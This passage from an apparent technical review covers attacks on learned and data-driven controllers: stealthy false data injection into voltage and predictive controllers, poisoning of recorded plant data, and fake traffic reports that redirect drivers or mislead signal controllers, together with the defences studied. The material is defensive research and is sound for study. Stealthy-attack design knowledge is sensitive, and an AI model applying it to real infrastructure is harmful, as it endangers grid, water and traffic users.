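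In that game the attacker could make two possible starting screens look alike. The controller scored 0.857 without an attacker, 0.759 with an attacker when neither player had memory, and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered more than half of the loss. But giving both players memory does not always help the controller. In a smaller game built by hand, it lowered the controller's value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker could then match its false reports to the controller's first move.

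### Acting on the worst state that fits the record

A simpler defence keeps a list of possible states instead of probabilities. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied this method, which Sun and Zheng had introduced two years earlier under the name belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. The controller keeps a set M of the true states that fit everything it has seen and done, and repeats three steps:

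1. It removes from M every state that could not have produced the latest report.
2. It looks up the value Q(m, a) of each action in each remaining state m, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest.
3. It replaces each remaining state with the states that could follow it after that action.

In the voltage example, if the voltage is known to start high, M contains only "high", then only "low", and so on, so the method reproduces the counting controller. If the starting voltage is unknown, M always contains both values, so both actions have a worst case of 0 and the method ranks them equally.

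The original method uses the worst case both in training and in choosing actions. To find out which matters more, Venkatesh and colleagues trained controllers with and without the worst case in the learning update, and tested each with two rules for choosing actions. The controller moves on a five-by-five grid for up to 1,000 steps, losing 1 point per step, gaining 10 at the goal and losing 10 at a bomb. The attacker can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The last column gives each controller's worst result over 21 learned attackers and a run without an attack, averaged over 500 training runs.

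| Learning update | Rule for acting | No attack | Worst of 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, true readings | Believe the report | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary, attacked readings | Believe the report | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary, attacked readings | Worst case over M | −732 | −848 |
| Worst case, attacked readings | Believe the report | −15 | −976 |
| Worst case, attacked readings | Worst case over M | −687 | −744 |

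Most of the protection comes from the rule for choosing actions. Training on attacked readings gave almost no protection by itself. That is another reason to want stronger tests of Chung and Zhang's controllers, although their learning method is different.

The protection greatly reduced performance on this grid. Without an attacker, the full method reached the 1,000-step limit in about 70 per cent of episodes. M still held between three and four cells on average, often including one next to the bomb, so the controller stayed still to avoid it. By these averages, an operator should prefer the full method to the ordinary controller only if the chance of an attack is above about three in four.

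The method did much better when errors were small compared with the map. On a continuous version of the grid, it scored 3.7 without an attack and 1.3 against a learned attacker, and the ordinary controller scored 4.1 and −18.1. A variant that used only the latest report scored −28.2 under attack. On a simulated pole balanced on a cart, random errors cut an ordinarily trained network's score to 291, while adding the rule for acting kept it at the maximum of 500. But in a follow-up with only two runs, doubling the allowed error reduced the worst score from 500 to 140.

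The attacker's knowledge also matters. On the five-by-five grid, attackers that could see the true cell but not M brought the full method down to −159 on average, and those that could also see M brought it down to −435.

The rule for acting takes 2 to 34 times as long per decision as an ordinary lookup, but a delay of about a millisecond hardly matters to a controller that acts once an hour. The size of a feeder is a bigger obstacle. For the pole, Venkatesh and colleagues checked two values of each of four quantities, or 16 combinations. Two values for each of 123 voltages would make about 10³⁷ combinations, so a feeder would need another way to find the worst case. The controller also needs a model of how the state changes. Demand and sunshine are hard to predict, so M would widen every hour until new readings narrowed it.

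### Who sets the allowed set

Every result so far depends on the designer's choice of which false measurements to allow. Chung and Zhang chose a limit of 0.1 to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states, and did not derive it from a detector or from what an intruder could do. Tjhay and colleagues based their 10 per cent limit for a transmission grid on a claim about detection, but they took that claim from other work.

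*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos, 2024) uses data to set a range for solar output and demand. It does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability. The "attacker" in this model is the forecast error. This is a sound way to prepare for bad forecasts, but an intruder does not have to stay within the range of past errors.

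In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Gupta and Yang (2018) set an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings of a balanced pole against a program that tries to recover the true reading before the controller uses it. They, too, base the limit on the false signal on normal variation. They set it at 2, 4 or 8 times the reading's standard deviation in normal operation to see how the defence copes as the limit grows. They warn that training the attacker's and defender's neural networks this way may not converge.

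Gupta and Yang's defence relies on true readings being consistent with one another. The pole's sensors report both the sine and the cosine of its angle, whose squares must add up to 1, so changing only one of them produces a pair that no real angle can give. The laws of power flow similarly constrain the voltages on a feeder. Chung and Zhang's attacker can shift each voltage independently, so the attacks they allow probably include many combinations that a consistency check would reject. They exclude any attack that shifts a reading by more than 0.1, even if no check would catch it.

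The size of the set of allowed reports also determines whether a robust policy must perform worse when there is no attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that if no allowed report changes which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack. They argue that this condition fails in only a negligible share of states in complex tasks, which is plausible when the errors are small compared with the distance between states that need different actions. In the alternating example, it fails in every state. It probably also fails in many of a feeder's states when errors can be as wide as the whole permitted voltage band, since a reading of 0.94 could come from a node at 1.04.

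None of the guarantees covers an attacker who goes outside the set. Chung and Zhang did not test errors larger than those they trained on, and Venkatesh and colleagues required every attack to stay inside. If a report contradicts everything in M, their controller goes back to treating the report as true. An operator could instead treat the contradiction as a sign of tampering and switch to settings that do not depend on the suspect readings.

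An error slightly above the assumed limit may produce no contradiction. Suppose the controller has correctly inferred that a voltage is between 0.97 and 0.99, and assumes errors of at most 0.02. The true value is 0.98, and the attacker reports 1.005, an error of 0.025. The controller concludes that the voltage is between 0.985 and 0.99, which excludes the true value, and nothing in its record reveals the mistake. Its later estimates build on this wrong range, which helps the attacker. A designer who is unsure of the limit can widen the set, though performance in normal operation then suffers, as the five-by-five grid shows. Another option is to derive the limit from what a detector would notice, as in "Predictive control against an attacker who stays within normal noise".

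## Predictive control against an attacker who stays within normal noise

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to falsify data in a way that some normal disturbance of the plant could explain. In a game model, this requirement becomes a stealth constraint. The plant's noise then helps to set the limit on the attack, whereas Chung and Zhang had to choose that limit by hand in their voltage study.

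To apply this constraint, the defender must know how the plant normally behaves. Engineers usually rely on a mathematical model for this, but a good model of a large plant is expensive to build. Data-enabled predictive control (DeePC) uses recorded plant data instead.

### Planning from recordings

A predictive controller plans its commands several steps ahead, carries out the first few, then plans again from new readings. *Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler, 2018) replaces the model in this procedure with recorded data. The method relies on Willems' fundamental lemma, which states that every possible stretch of behaviour of a linear system that does not change over time is a weighted sum of recorded stretches, provided that the recorded commands varied enough.

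Take a tank whose level rises by whatever the pump adds. The controller does not know this rule and has only two recorded moments:

| | Level | Pump | Next level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The level is now 4 and should be 1. Twice the second row minus the first gives a level of 4, a pump setting of −3 and a next level of 1, so the controller sets the pump to −3.

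In general, the recorded stretches form the columns of two matrices, U for commands and Y for readings. The controller looks for a list of weights g that satisfies

U_p g = recent commands, Y_p g = recent readings

where p marks the rows for the past. The rows for the future, marked f, then give the planned commands U_f g and the predicted readings Y_f g. Among all the weights that fit the past, the controller picks those with the cheapest future.

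With m commands, n state variables, and T_p past and T_f future steps, the recording needs at least (m + 1)(T_p + T_f + n) − 1 samples. For a simulated four-rotor drone, this was 214 samples, or 21 seconds of flight. In 30 repeated tests, DeePC did better on the control objective and broke fewer limits than a predictive controller with a model fitted to the data. Coulson and colleagues proved that DeePC and ordinary predictive control issue identical commands for a linear system without noise.

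### The game

Bhowmik, Bopardikar and Hespanha, in *Data-Driven Robust Control Under Input-Output Stealthy Attacks*, turn DeePC into a game. The attacker can falsify the recent readings and add to the commands, and knows the true disturbance D and the defender's planned commands. The defender knows only that the length of D (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most Δ. Both have the same clean recordings. If the data become inconsistent with normal behaviour, the defender wins, regardless of the cost so far.

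The defender solves

min over g, max over D̂ and Â, of ‖Y_f g − y*‖² + ‖U_f g + F_f D̂ + G_f Â‖² + λ‖g‖²

subject to z = M_p g + F_p D̂ + G_p Â and ‖D̂‖ ≤ Δ

Here y* is the target, z is the recent record as the defender sees it, and M_p stacks U_p on Y_p. D̂ and Â are the disturbance and attack that the defender guards against, and F and G mark the entries that the disturbance and the attack, respectively, can change. The second term is the effort of the commands that reach the plant, and λ penalizes large weights.

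The attacker solves

max over A, g̃ and D̃, of ‖Y_f g̃ − y*‖² + ‖U_f g̃ + F_f D̃‖²

subject to z₀ + G A = M g̃ + F D̃, ‖D̃‖ ≤ Δ and ‖g̃ − g*‖ ≤ δ

Here z₀ is the true record followed by the planned commands, and M stacks U_p, Y_p and U_f. The equation is the stealth constraint, which requires weights g̃ and a permitted disturbance D̃ that would have produced the falsified data without an attack. The last condition keeps g̃ within δ of g*, the weights the attacker calculates for the unattacked plant.

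For example, suppose the defender knows that a valve is at position 1 and that sensor noise never exceeds 0.01, so it accepts readings from 0.99 to 1.01. If the true noise is 0, the attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.01 either way without being detected. If the true noise is +0.01, the attacker cannot raise the reading but can lower it by up to 0.02.

The attacker has more freedom when there are many sensors, because Δ limits the overall size of the disturbance, not the size of each entry. In one of Bhowmik and colleagues' runs, the disturbance has 42 entries and Δ is 0.01. Noise spread evenly would be about 0.0015 per entry, but an attacker can put the full 0.01, more than six times as much, into a single reading. With 10,000 entries, the factor would be 100.

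Real noise also rarely has a firm maximum. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, assume random noise and compare each reading with a prediction from the previous ones. They prove that false alarms are rare when the attacker strikes only intermittently, and that the test seldom misses attacks above a certain strength. (Detectors that learn come under "Traffic routing under false travel times".)

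### Why there is no ordinary saddle point

A saddle point requires both players to optimise the same quantity under the same constraints. Here the attacker's best attack depends on the true D, while the defender plans for a worst case that may never occur, and the two problems have different constraints. Bhowmik and colleagues conclude that the game as a whole has no saddle point.

Unequal information does not always have this effect. Kaplowitz and colleagues' game of false reports has an equilibrium when both players know the probability of each starting state, whereas Bhowmik and colleagues' defender knows only a bound. Ugrinovskii and Langbort (2017), in *Controller-jammer game models of Denial of Service in control systems*, study a jammer who hides among ordinary lost messages. Both players see the state of the plant, and the paper derives conditions under which a saddle point exists.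 At the saddle point, the jammer chooses randomly between two ways of disturbing the link. In an earlier model, the jammer gave itself away by blocking messages whenever the plant crossed certain thresholds.

Without a saddle point, the defender can still use a security policy, a minimax policy that uses only the record and guards against everything the defender does not know. Hespanha and Bopardikar point out in *Output-Feedback linear quadratic robust control under actuation and deception attacks*, the 2018 version of the game with a known model, that the true cost never exceeds this policy's worst-case cost, called the security value, whatever the attacker does.

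Bhowmik and colleagues also give conditions for a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change, given what it knows. First, the slopes of both problems must be zero once the constraints are taken into account. Second, the variables must be at their limits, with D̂ and D̃ of length exactly Δ and g̃ exactly δ from g*. Third, every small change that the constraints allow the attacker must lower its payoff, though a large change could still raise it.

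The defender cannot compute this equilibrium because that requires the true disturbance, but it can compute its own side. In the 2018 version, the conditions contain one unknown multiplier, which penalizes the disturbance. The other equations are linear once the multiplier is fixed, so the defender tries different values until D̂ has length Δ. The search always succeeds if Δ is small enough.

As written, the data-enabled version appears to lose the guarantee. The weights g determine both the plan and the state of the plant, and the defender chooses them to lower the cost. In the tank example, suppose the reading is 4, the target is 1, and the attacker may have falsified the reading by any amount. Setting both weights to 0.2 corresponds to a tank that is already at 1 and needs no pumping. The defender can then attribute the reading to an attack and expect a cost of only 0.08λ, although the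 tank may be at 4. The 2018 version avoids this by including the starting state in the worst case.

### Attacks that leave no trace

If an attack could harm the plant without changing any reading, the attacker could make it arbitrarily large. Hespanha and Bopardikar therefore require that no attack have exactly the same effect on the readings as a different starting state. In their example, a moving body reports its position and velocity. The condition holds if the attacker falsifies only the velocity, because the velocity can be worked out from the positions. It fails if the attacker falsifies the position, because no other reading shows where the body is. The condition allows disturbances to hide small attacks, since the bound on the disturbances limits how large a hidden attack can be.

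Bhowmik and colleagues state a stricter version of the condition, which requires that no combination of disturbance and attack cancel out in the record. Their example fails it because the model allows a disturbance in every past command and reading, and a large enough disturbance can cancel any attack. Their attacker can also falsify every past position, which breaks the 2018 condition. Only δ then keeps the attack finite. The designer must choose δ, and the paper does not give the value used in its simulation.

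### The simulation and a real network

The test system has two state variables, position and velocity, and the defender plans 15 commands to bring the body to a position of 0.5 and stop it there. The attacker adds a constant push to the commands and falsifies the first readings. With Δ = 0.01, Bhowmik and colleagues report that the attacker can do less as the true disturbance grows from 0 towards 0.01. They show this only in plots of two runs, which also differ in the length of the past record (5 steps and 9). The result may not hold in general, because in the valve example extra noise stops the attacker from pushing in one direction but lets it push in the other.

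In the 2018 simulation, which had no true disturbance, raising the assumed disturbance bound from 0.0001 to 0.0005 gave the attacker more room and raised the defender's cost. An operator who loosens the bound to avoid false alarms therefore helps a hidden attacker.

A water network or power grid is far larger than the system in this test. By the formula above, a network with 50 controlled pumps and valves, 200 state variables, and 10 past and 15 future steps needs 11,474 samples, or eight days of recording at one a minute. During that time, all 50 controls have to vary independently and the network must not change. Computing time matters less. *RDS-DeePC* (2025) estimates that computing a plan from 5,000 samples takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, and that this number grows with the cube of the number of recorded stretches. Some 11,000 stretches would take over a trillion operations, which a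 fast computer can do in seconds.

The game also covers only one plan, made in advance, with no new readings along the way. It ends in the defender's favour when the intruder is detected, so it leaves out intruders who do not mind being noticed once the damage is done.

### When the recordings are false

Bhowmik and colleagues assume that the attacker never touched the recorded data. Recordings may deserve more trust than live readings. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, note that operators have less time to validate live readings, and that an attacker can disturb a sensor's surroundings even if its signal is encrypted. In their simulations, calculated changes to live readings caused about ten times the tracking error of random ones.

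An attacker may also get access to the recorded data, during the experiment or afterwards. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) shows that even very small changes to the data can make controllers built from it much worse.

The tank example shows why this is hard to notice. If an attacker multiplies every stored level by 0.4, the record exactly matches that of a tank with 2.5 times the area, so the controller pumps 2.5 times too hard. A level 3 units above the target ends up 4.5 below it, then 6.75 above, and so on.

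Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) that no test on the recorded data alone can reliably detect an attack that stays within normal noise, even if the operator knows how many channels the attacker changed. They also prove that recordings from unprotected storage cannot improve a worst-case guarantee, so a designer who wants such a guarantee does best to ignore them. The designer also cannot guarantee that a reading stays within its safety limits if its recording was unprotected.

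The remedy, Secure DeePC, starts with only the protected recordings and adds a small random signal to the commands. Once the commands have varied enough, it learns from live readings how the unprotected quantities depend on the protected ones. It uses this relation to rebuild the unprotected recordings, which also exposes the attack. After that, it runs ordinary DeePC.

Shinohara and colleagues tested secure DeePC on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart. The attacker had falsified the recorded speed of the cart. Ordinary DeePC lost control in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected recordings followed its target but exceeded the speed limit. Secure DeePC exceeded it slightly at the start and then stayed within every limit.

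The first phase takes at most 39 steps by their formula, or about four seconds. This time grows quickly with the size of the system, and could reach two weeks on the network of 50 pumps and valves. The method also needs a system without noise and protected readings from which its state can be determined. Most importantly, it assumes that the live readings are true, whereas Bhowmik and colleagues assume that the recordings are true. Shinohara and colleagues leave the case where both are false to future work.

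### Misleading an opponent who learns

The defender can exploit the same weakness when the attacker has to learn. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can measure a system's state but does not know its equations, and must learn the best attack from observation. The attacker's goal resembles that in the linear-quadratic game of frequency control. The defender knows both the equations and the attacker's goal. While the attacker gathers data, the defender adds a feedback signal that changes how the system behaves, so the attacker learns an attack suited to the wrong system.

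On a simulated aircraft with five state variables, nine of the ten numbers that define the attack fell to less than 28 per cent of their optimal values. The benefit depended on the penalty the model placed on the attacker's effort. With a low penalty, the attack would have made the aircraft unstable, and the deception prevented this. At the highest penalty tested, the deception reduced the disturbance to the aircraft by only about 2 per cent.

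Fotiadis and colleagues note that the roles can be reversed, and that misleading a defender who learns a controller is mathematically the easier problem. An intruder could add a hidden feedback signal while the operator records data. Protecting the stored data would not help, because the readings would accurately record how the plant behaved under the intruder's influence. The intruder would need an accurate model of the plant and access to its actuators throughout the recording.

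## Traffic routing under false travel times

Drivers choose their own routes, often with an app that estimates travel times from other drivers' phones, so an attacker who falsifies those times can redirect thousands of cars without tampering with traffic lights. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) model a game between such an attacker and a detector that decides only when to raise an alarm. They cite a case in which researchers made Google Maps show a jam on a street that had none, and the app sent cars elsewhere.

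### The game

The time a car needs for a road depends on how many cars are on it:

W = f × (1 + b(n/c)ᵖ)

Here f is the travel time on an empty road, n the number of cars, c the road's capacity, and b and p set how sharply congestion slows traffic. With the common values b = 0.15 and p = 4, a road at capacity takes 15 per cent longer than an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long. At each junction, a driver takes a road with probability proportional to exp(−θC), where C is the displayed time to the destination by that road. A larger θ means drivers follow the app more strictly.

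Suppose that 100 cars can take either of two roads, each with f = 10 time steps and a capacity of 50, and that θ is 1. With true readings, the cars split evenly and each trip takes 11.5 steps. If the attacker adds a false delay of 2 steps to one road, 88 cars take the other, where the trip now takes 24.4 steps, and the average trip rises to 22.7 steps. Because this jam is real, true readings would send the next drivers to the emptier road, so the attacker has to keep raising the false delay. The detector's data therefore contain both false delays and the real jams they caused.

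The payoffs are

attacker's gain = sum over trips of s × T

detector's loss = sum over trips of s × T + C_f × F

where s is the number of cars on a trip, T the number of steps the trip takes, F the number of false alarms and C_f the cost of each. An alarm during an attack removes the false delays for the rest of the run. An alarm counts as false if no attack is under way.

The attacker sees the whole network and every car's position, origin and destination, while the detector sees only the displayed travel times over the last five steps. The rules don't limit the size of the false delays, whereas the stealth constraint in predictive control does restrict the attacker. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the risk of detection is enough to restrain a rational attacker.

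### Cycling, and how the double oracle method stops it

In the two-sensor game, the obvious way to train both sides, letting each learn a best response to the other in turn, never settles. After four moves, both players are back where they started. According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), training against the latest opponent relies on the assumption that a policy that beats that opponent also beats all the earlier ones, which is false in cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors.

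In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the double oracle method, which keeps the old strategies. It starts with one strategy for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies collected so far. A linear program gives a mixed strategy for each player.
2. For each player, find the best response to the other's mixture among all possible strategies, including those not yet collected.
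3. Add these responses to the collection. If neither is new, stop.

The table shows the two-sensor game when the controller starts with A and the attacker starts by falsifying A.

| Round | Controller's options | Attacker's options | Controller's mixture | Value is at least | Value is at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A | always A | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | A, B | A | always B | 0 | 5 |
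| 3 | A, B | A, B | A one time in three | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The lower bound is the controller's loss when it plays its best response to the attacker's current mixture. The upper bound is its loss when the attacker plays its best response to the controller's current mixture. The bounds meet at the minimax loss in round 3. The cycle stops because the attack on A stays in the collection when the attacker adds the attack on B, so the controller has to guard against both.

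Here double oracle collected every strategy, as it must in rock-paper-scissors, but it often needs far fewer in larger games. McMahan and colleagues used it to plan a robot's path past hidden sensors, which an opponent could place in 92 ways. Solving the whole game as one linear program took almost two and a half hours. Double oracle took 18 seconds and 30 rounds, and it never collected paths with pointless loops.

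The double oracle algorithm is not guaranteed to be this fast. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct a game where each player picks a number and the higher one wins a point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best reply to the highest number collected so far is the next number up, so the algorithm moves up one number per round. If a player picks the number through 20 yes-or-no moves that the opponent can't see, the algorithm has about a million numbers to go through, although the equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest. They add that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds usually give strong play, even in very large games.

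### Learning the best responses

In the routing game, nobody can search all possible attack policies for the best one. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaces the exact search in step 2 with reinforcement learning, a method it calls policy-space response oracles. For each practice run, the program draws an opponent from the current mixture. The mixture stays fixed during training, so training is again a single-player problem. The program then simulates the new policy against all the stored opponents to fill in the table for the next linear program. Training only against the newest opponent, as in the cycle above, is a special case in which the mixture puts all its weight on the last policy.

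Lanctot and colleagues also point out that a new policy trained against the equilibrium mixture gets no practice in situations that the mixture never produces. They therefore give every stored policy at least a small probability.

Eghtesad and colleagues start with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm. In each of ten rounds, they train a new attacker for 5 million steps and then a new detector for 2 million. They acknowledge that the convergence theorem for double oracle requires exact best responses. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method still converges with learned responses in a finite game if training always has some chance of finding a better response when one exists. Convergence may take many more than ten rounds.

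### Results on three networks

Eghtesad and colleagues tested the method on two randomly generated road networks and on a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The first column of results compares travel time when both learned players are in the game to travel time in normal traffic. The other two columns compare each learned player with its best rival.

| Network | Travel time above normal | Attack: gain over best rival | Defence: gain over best rival |
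| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 junctions, 16 roads | 35% | 19% | 4% |
| 20 junctions, 55 roads | 24% | 11% | 34% |
| Sioux Falls: 24 junctions, 76 roads | 38% | 22% | 14% |

One baseline attack spreads a fixed amount of false delay over the roads in proportion to the traffic demand on each. Another adds random delays in one district. The baseline detector fits a normal distribution to travel times recorded without an attack and raises an alarm when recent readings are too unlikely under that distribution. The learned detector kept travel times lower than the baseline detector, and it remained effective against the baseline attacks, which it had not been trained on.

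The differences are statistically clear over 64 runs each, but the runs all come from one trained solution per network, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The traffic was also unusually regular, since the number of cars on each trip varied by only 0.05 per cent in either direction and the model has no accidents or public events. Eghtesad and colleagues expect a detector to learn to ignore jams caused by such events, but this simulation couldn't test that.

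### What a freshly trained attacker would add

At a Nash equilibrium, no attack in the attack set does better than the equilibrium attack. Beating a few rival attacks shows only that those few do worse, and the rivals here follow fixed rules that don't adapt to the detector.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, show how misleading such matches can be. In a small poker game, a learned player lost 0.72 per game to a strong opponent close to equilibrium. A best response to the same player would have won about 2.4 per game, as much as a best response would win against a player who chose at random. To estimate a best response's winnings in large games, they train a new opponent against the frozen policy, as Littman did in the football game.

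The detector could be tested in the same way. The tester would freeze the final mixture of detectors, train several new attackers from different starting points, ideally for longer than the original 5 million steps, and report how much more travel time the best of them causes than the equilibrium attacker does. The new attackers should also be able to lower displayed travel times, which the routing game's equations allow but the trained attackers could not do. Making a jammed road look clear would draw more cars into the jam.

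Finding no improvement would not prove an equilibrium, because a learned response gives only a lower bound on what a player could gain by changing policy, as Bighashdel and colleagues explain. They call a pair of policies a "resource-bounded" equilibrium if nobody has managed to improve on it with the computing power available. The lower bound can be far below the true gain. Against a poker player that always calls, the opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues won only 69 per cent of the possible winnings. The bounds in the double oracle table are also no longer guaranteed when they are computed from learned responses.

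Results from Go suggest that the test is worth running. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a defender over nine rounds against successive attackers. The final defender beat all the first eight attackers. The team then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing budget. This new attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, well above what the program needs to outplay humans. More search made the defender harder to beat, but the ninth-round attacker still won 42 per cent of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

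Tseng and colleagues did not use an equilibrium mixture, so their result doesn't show that the routing detector would fail too. But their defender, like the routing detector, looked strong against every opponent it had trained against.

### Does the false-alarm cost leave the game zero-sum?

The detector is penalized for false alarms, but the attacker doesn't gain from them, so the payoffs don't add up to zero. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one, because the penalty depends only on the detector's own strategy.

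The principle behind this argument is sound. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) states that adding an amount to one player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged if the amount depends only on the other player's choice. If false alarms depended only on the detector, one could add the defender's loss from them to the attacker's payoffs. This would make the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's incentives.

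*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a game that meets this condition. The defender sorts visitors into attackers and ordinary users, and the false alarms come from ordinary users, who behave the same way whatever the attacker does.

In the routing game, an alarm is false only if no attack is under way at that step, so the number of false alarms depends on when the attacker starts. A detector that raises the alarm at all 50 steps of a run is penalized for no false alarms if the attacker starts immediately, and for 50 if the attacker never starts.

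A one-step version shows what this changes. Suppose that an undetected attack adds 4 to travel time and a false alarm costs 1:

| | Attack | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | both 0 | detector loses 1, attacker gains 0 |
| No alarm | detector loses 4, attacker gains 4 | both 0 |

In every equilibrium of this game, the detector always raises the alarm. A zero-sum version that counts a false alarm as a gain for the attacker has a different solution, in which the detector raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time and the attacker attacks 20 per cent of the time. But a real attacker gains nothing from a false alarm, so it would always attack against an 80 per cent chance of an alarm, and the detector would then do better by always raising the alarm.

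The zero-sum solution still limits the detector's expected loss if the game includes a penalty for false alarms, but it doesn't predict what the attacker will do. Raising the alarm 80 per cent of the time keeps the expected loss at 0.8 or below whatever the attacker does, whereas always raising it gives a loss of 1 if there is no attack.

The training method has a related problem, because the attackers' reward depended only on travel time, while the detectors' reward also included a penalty for false alarms. The linear program uses a single number for each pair of policies, which can match the attackers' reward or the detectors', but not both. The double oracle theorem would therefore not apply directly even if every learned response were exact.

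This probably made little difference in the experiments, because Eghtesad and colleagues set the penalty for a false alarm to 1, which by their formulas is the same as for one car spending one more step on the road.

By the same formulas, a detector that raised the alarm at every step would never lose more than 50 above normal travel time. The learned detectors let travel time rise by 24 to 38 per cent, which is more than 50 in any network where normal travel totals more than about 210 car-steps. This may be because drivers act on the first false readings before an alarm can take effect, or because the simulation counts cars in large units. Otherwise, the learned detectors are far from equilibrium. Adding a constant alarm to the comparison would help to settle this.

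A constant alarm would be a poor policy in a real city. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that operators respond to an alarm by blocking data from untrusted sources or going back to historical averages, so drivers would lose live traffic information even when there was no attack.

### An attacker who sees one road

The attacker in the routing game sees every car, but *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) assumes an attacker with very little information. The attacker targets a learned controller for the traffic lights at a simulated junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds the controller reads the queue and the longest wait in each lane, partly from reports that vehicles send, and chooses which lanes get a green light. Without an attack, cars wait 5.3 seconds on average, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed timetable.

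The attacker sees only the traffic on its own approach to the junction and which lights are green. It can only add imaginary cars to the reported queues on that approach. It first trains a copy of the controller by imitation. The copy matches the controller's choice 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a copy that sees all the approaches. The attacker then uses the copy to decide how many cars to add. The table shows the average wait in seconds over eight simulated traffic patterns.

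| Attacker | Up to 10 false cars per lane | Up to 20 false cars per lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a random number of cars | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Uses a copy, sees its own approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Uses a copy, sees all approaches | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always adds the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |

An attacker who knows nothing about the controller and always reports the longest queue allowed does at least as much damage as the one with the copy. In a separate comparison, an attacker with full access to the controller's neural network raised the wait only to 17.0 seconds with ten false cars. Removing the limits on which readings the attacker could change, and in which direction, raised it to 56.4 seconds. In this setting, the limits on falsifying readings affected the damage much more than the attacker's knowledge did.

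With ten false cars per lane, the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The controller gave the attacker's approach more green time, which would have been correct if the queue had been real. When Saleh and colleagues repeated the attack on five separately trained controllers, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, so the main results come from one of the more vulnerable controllers.

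Earlier attacks on signal control required much more access. Saleh and colleagues compare their own attack with seven of these. One needs the controller's internal weights, the other six need several points of attack, and all seven need information from beyond a single approach to an intersection.

The attacker's knowledge made little difference in Cologne because all the limited attackers had the same useful move, claiming a longer queue. An attacker on a road network has to decide on which of up to 76 roads to falsify the travel time, by how much and when, while avoiding a detector. The Cologne tests have no detector, and always reporting the longest queue there more than triples the average wait. An operator would probably notice that, so knowledge may matter more when the attacker has to stay hidden.

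For the routing detector, an all-seeing attacker is the cautious assumption, because an attacker who sees less has no extra options.

### After the alarm

In the routing game, an alarm during an attack ends the false delays at once. Real operators would still need to estimate the traffic after they stop trusting the readings. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for traffic lights. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise from data in small steps, to rebuild the likely true readings from the corrupted ones, the recent past and the last signal setting. The existing controller then acts on the rebuilt readings. The network trains on data from several cities so that it can work in a new one with little or no extra training.

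In simulations based on traffic in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, rebuilding the readings reduced average travel time under attack by 6.8 per cent, apparently compared with RobustLight, a similar earlier method. When sensors failed, the reduction was 12.8 per cent. In one Jinan scenario, an attack raised a learned controller's average trip to 521 seconds, longer than the 428 seconds under a fixed timetable. RobustLight reduced the average to 388 seconds, and the new method reduced it to 286. In one Hangzhou scenario, however, RobustLight did slightly better (334 seconds against 342).

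Li and colleagues also ran sensors, computers and a commercial signal controller at a real junction for nine hours, without an attack. They estimate that reading the sensors, rebuilding the data and choosing a signal takes about 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle, so speed is not an obstacle.

The method relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious readings, but the simulations skip detection and rebuild every attacked reading. The adaptive attacks adapt to the controller's policy but not to the rebuilding step, so a new attacker trained against both might do more damage. Saleh and colleagues likewise think designers should test defences for their junction against an attacker who reacts to those defences.

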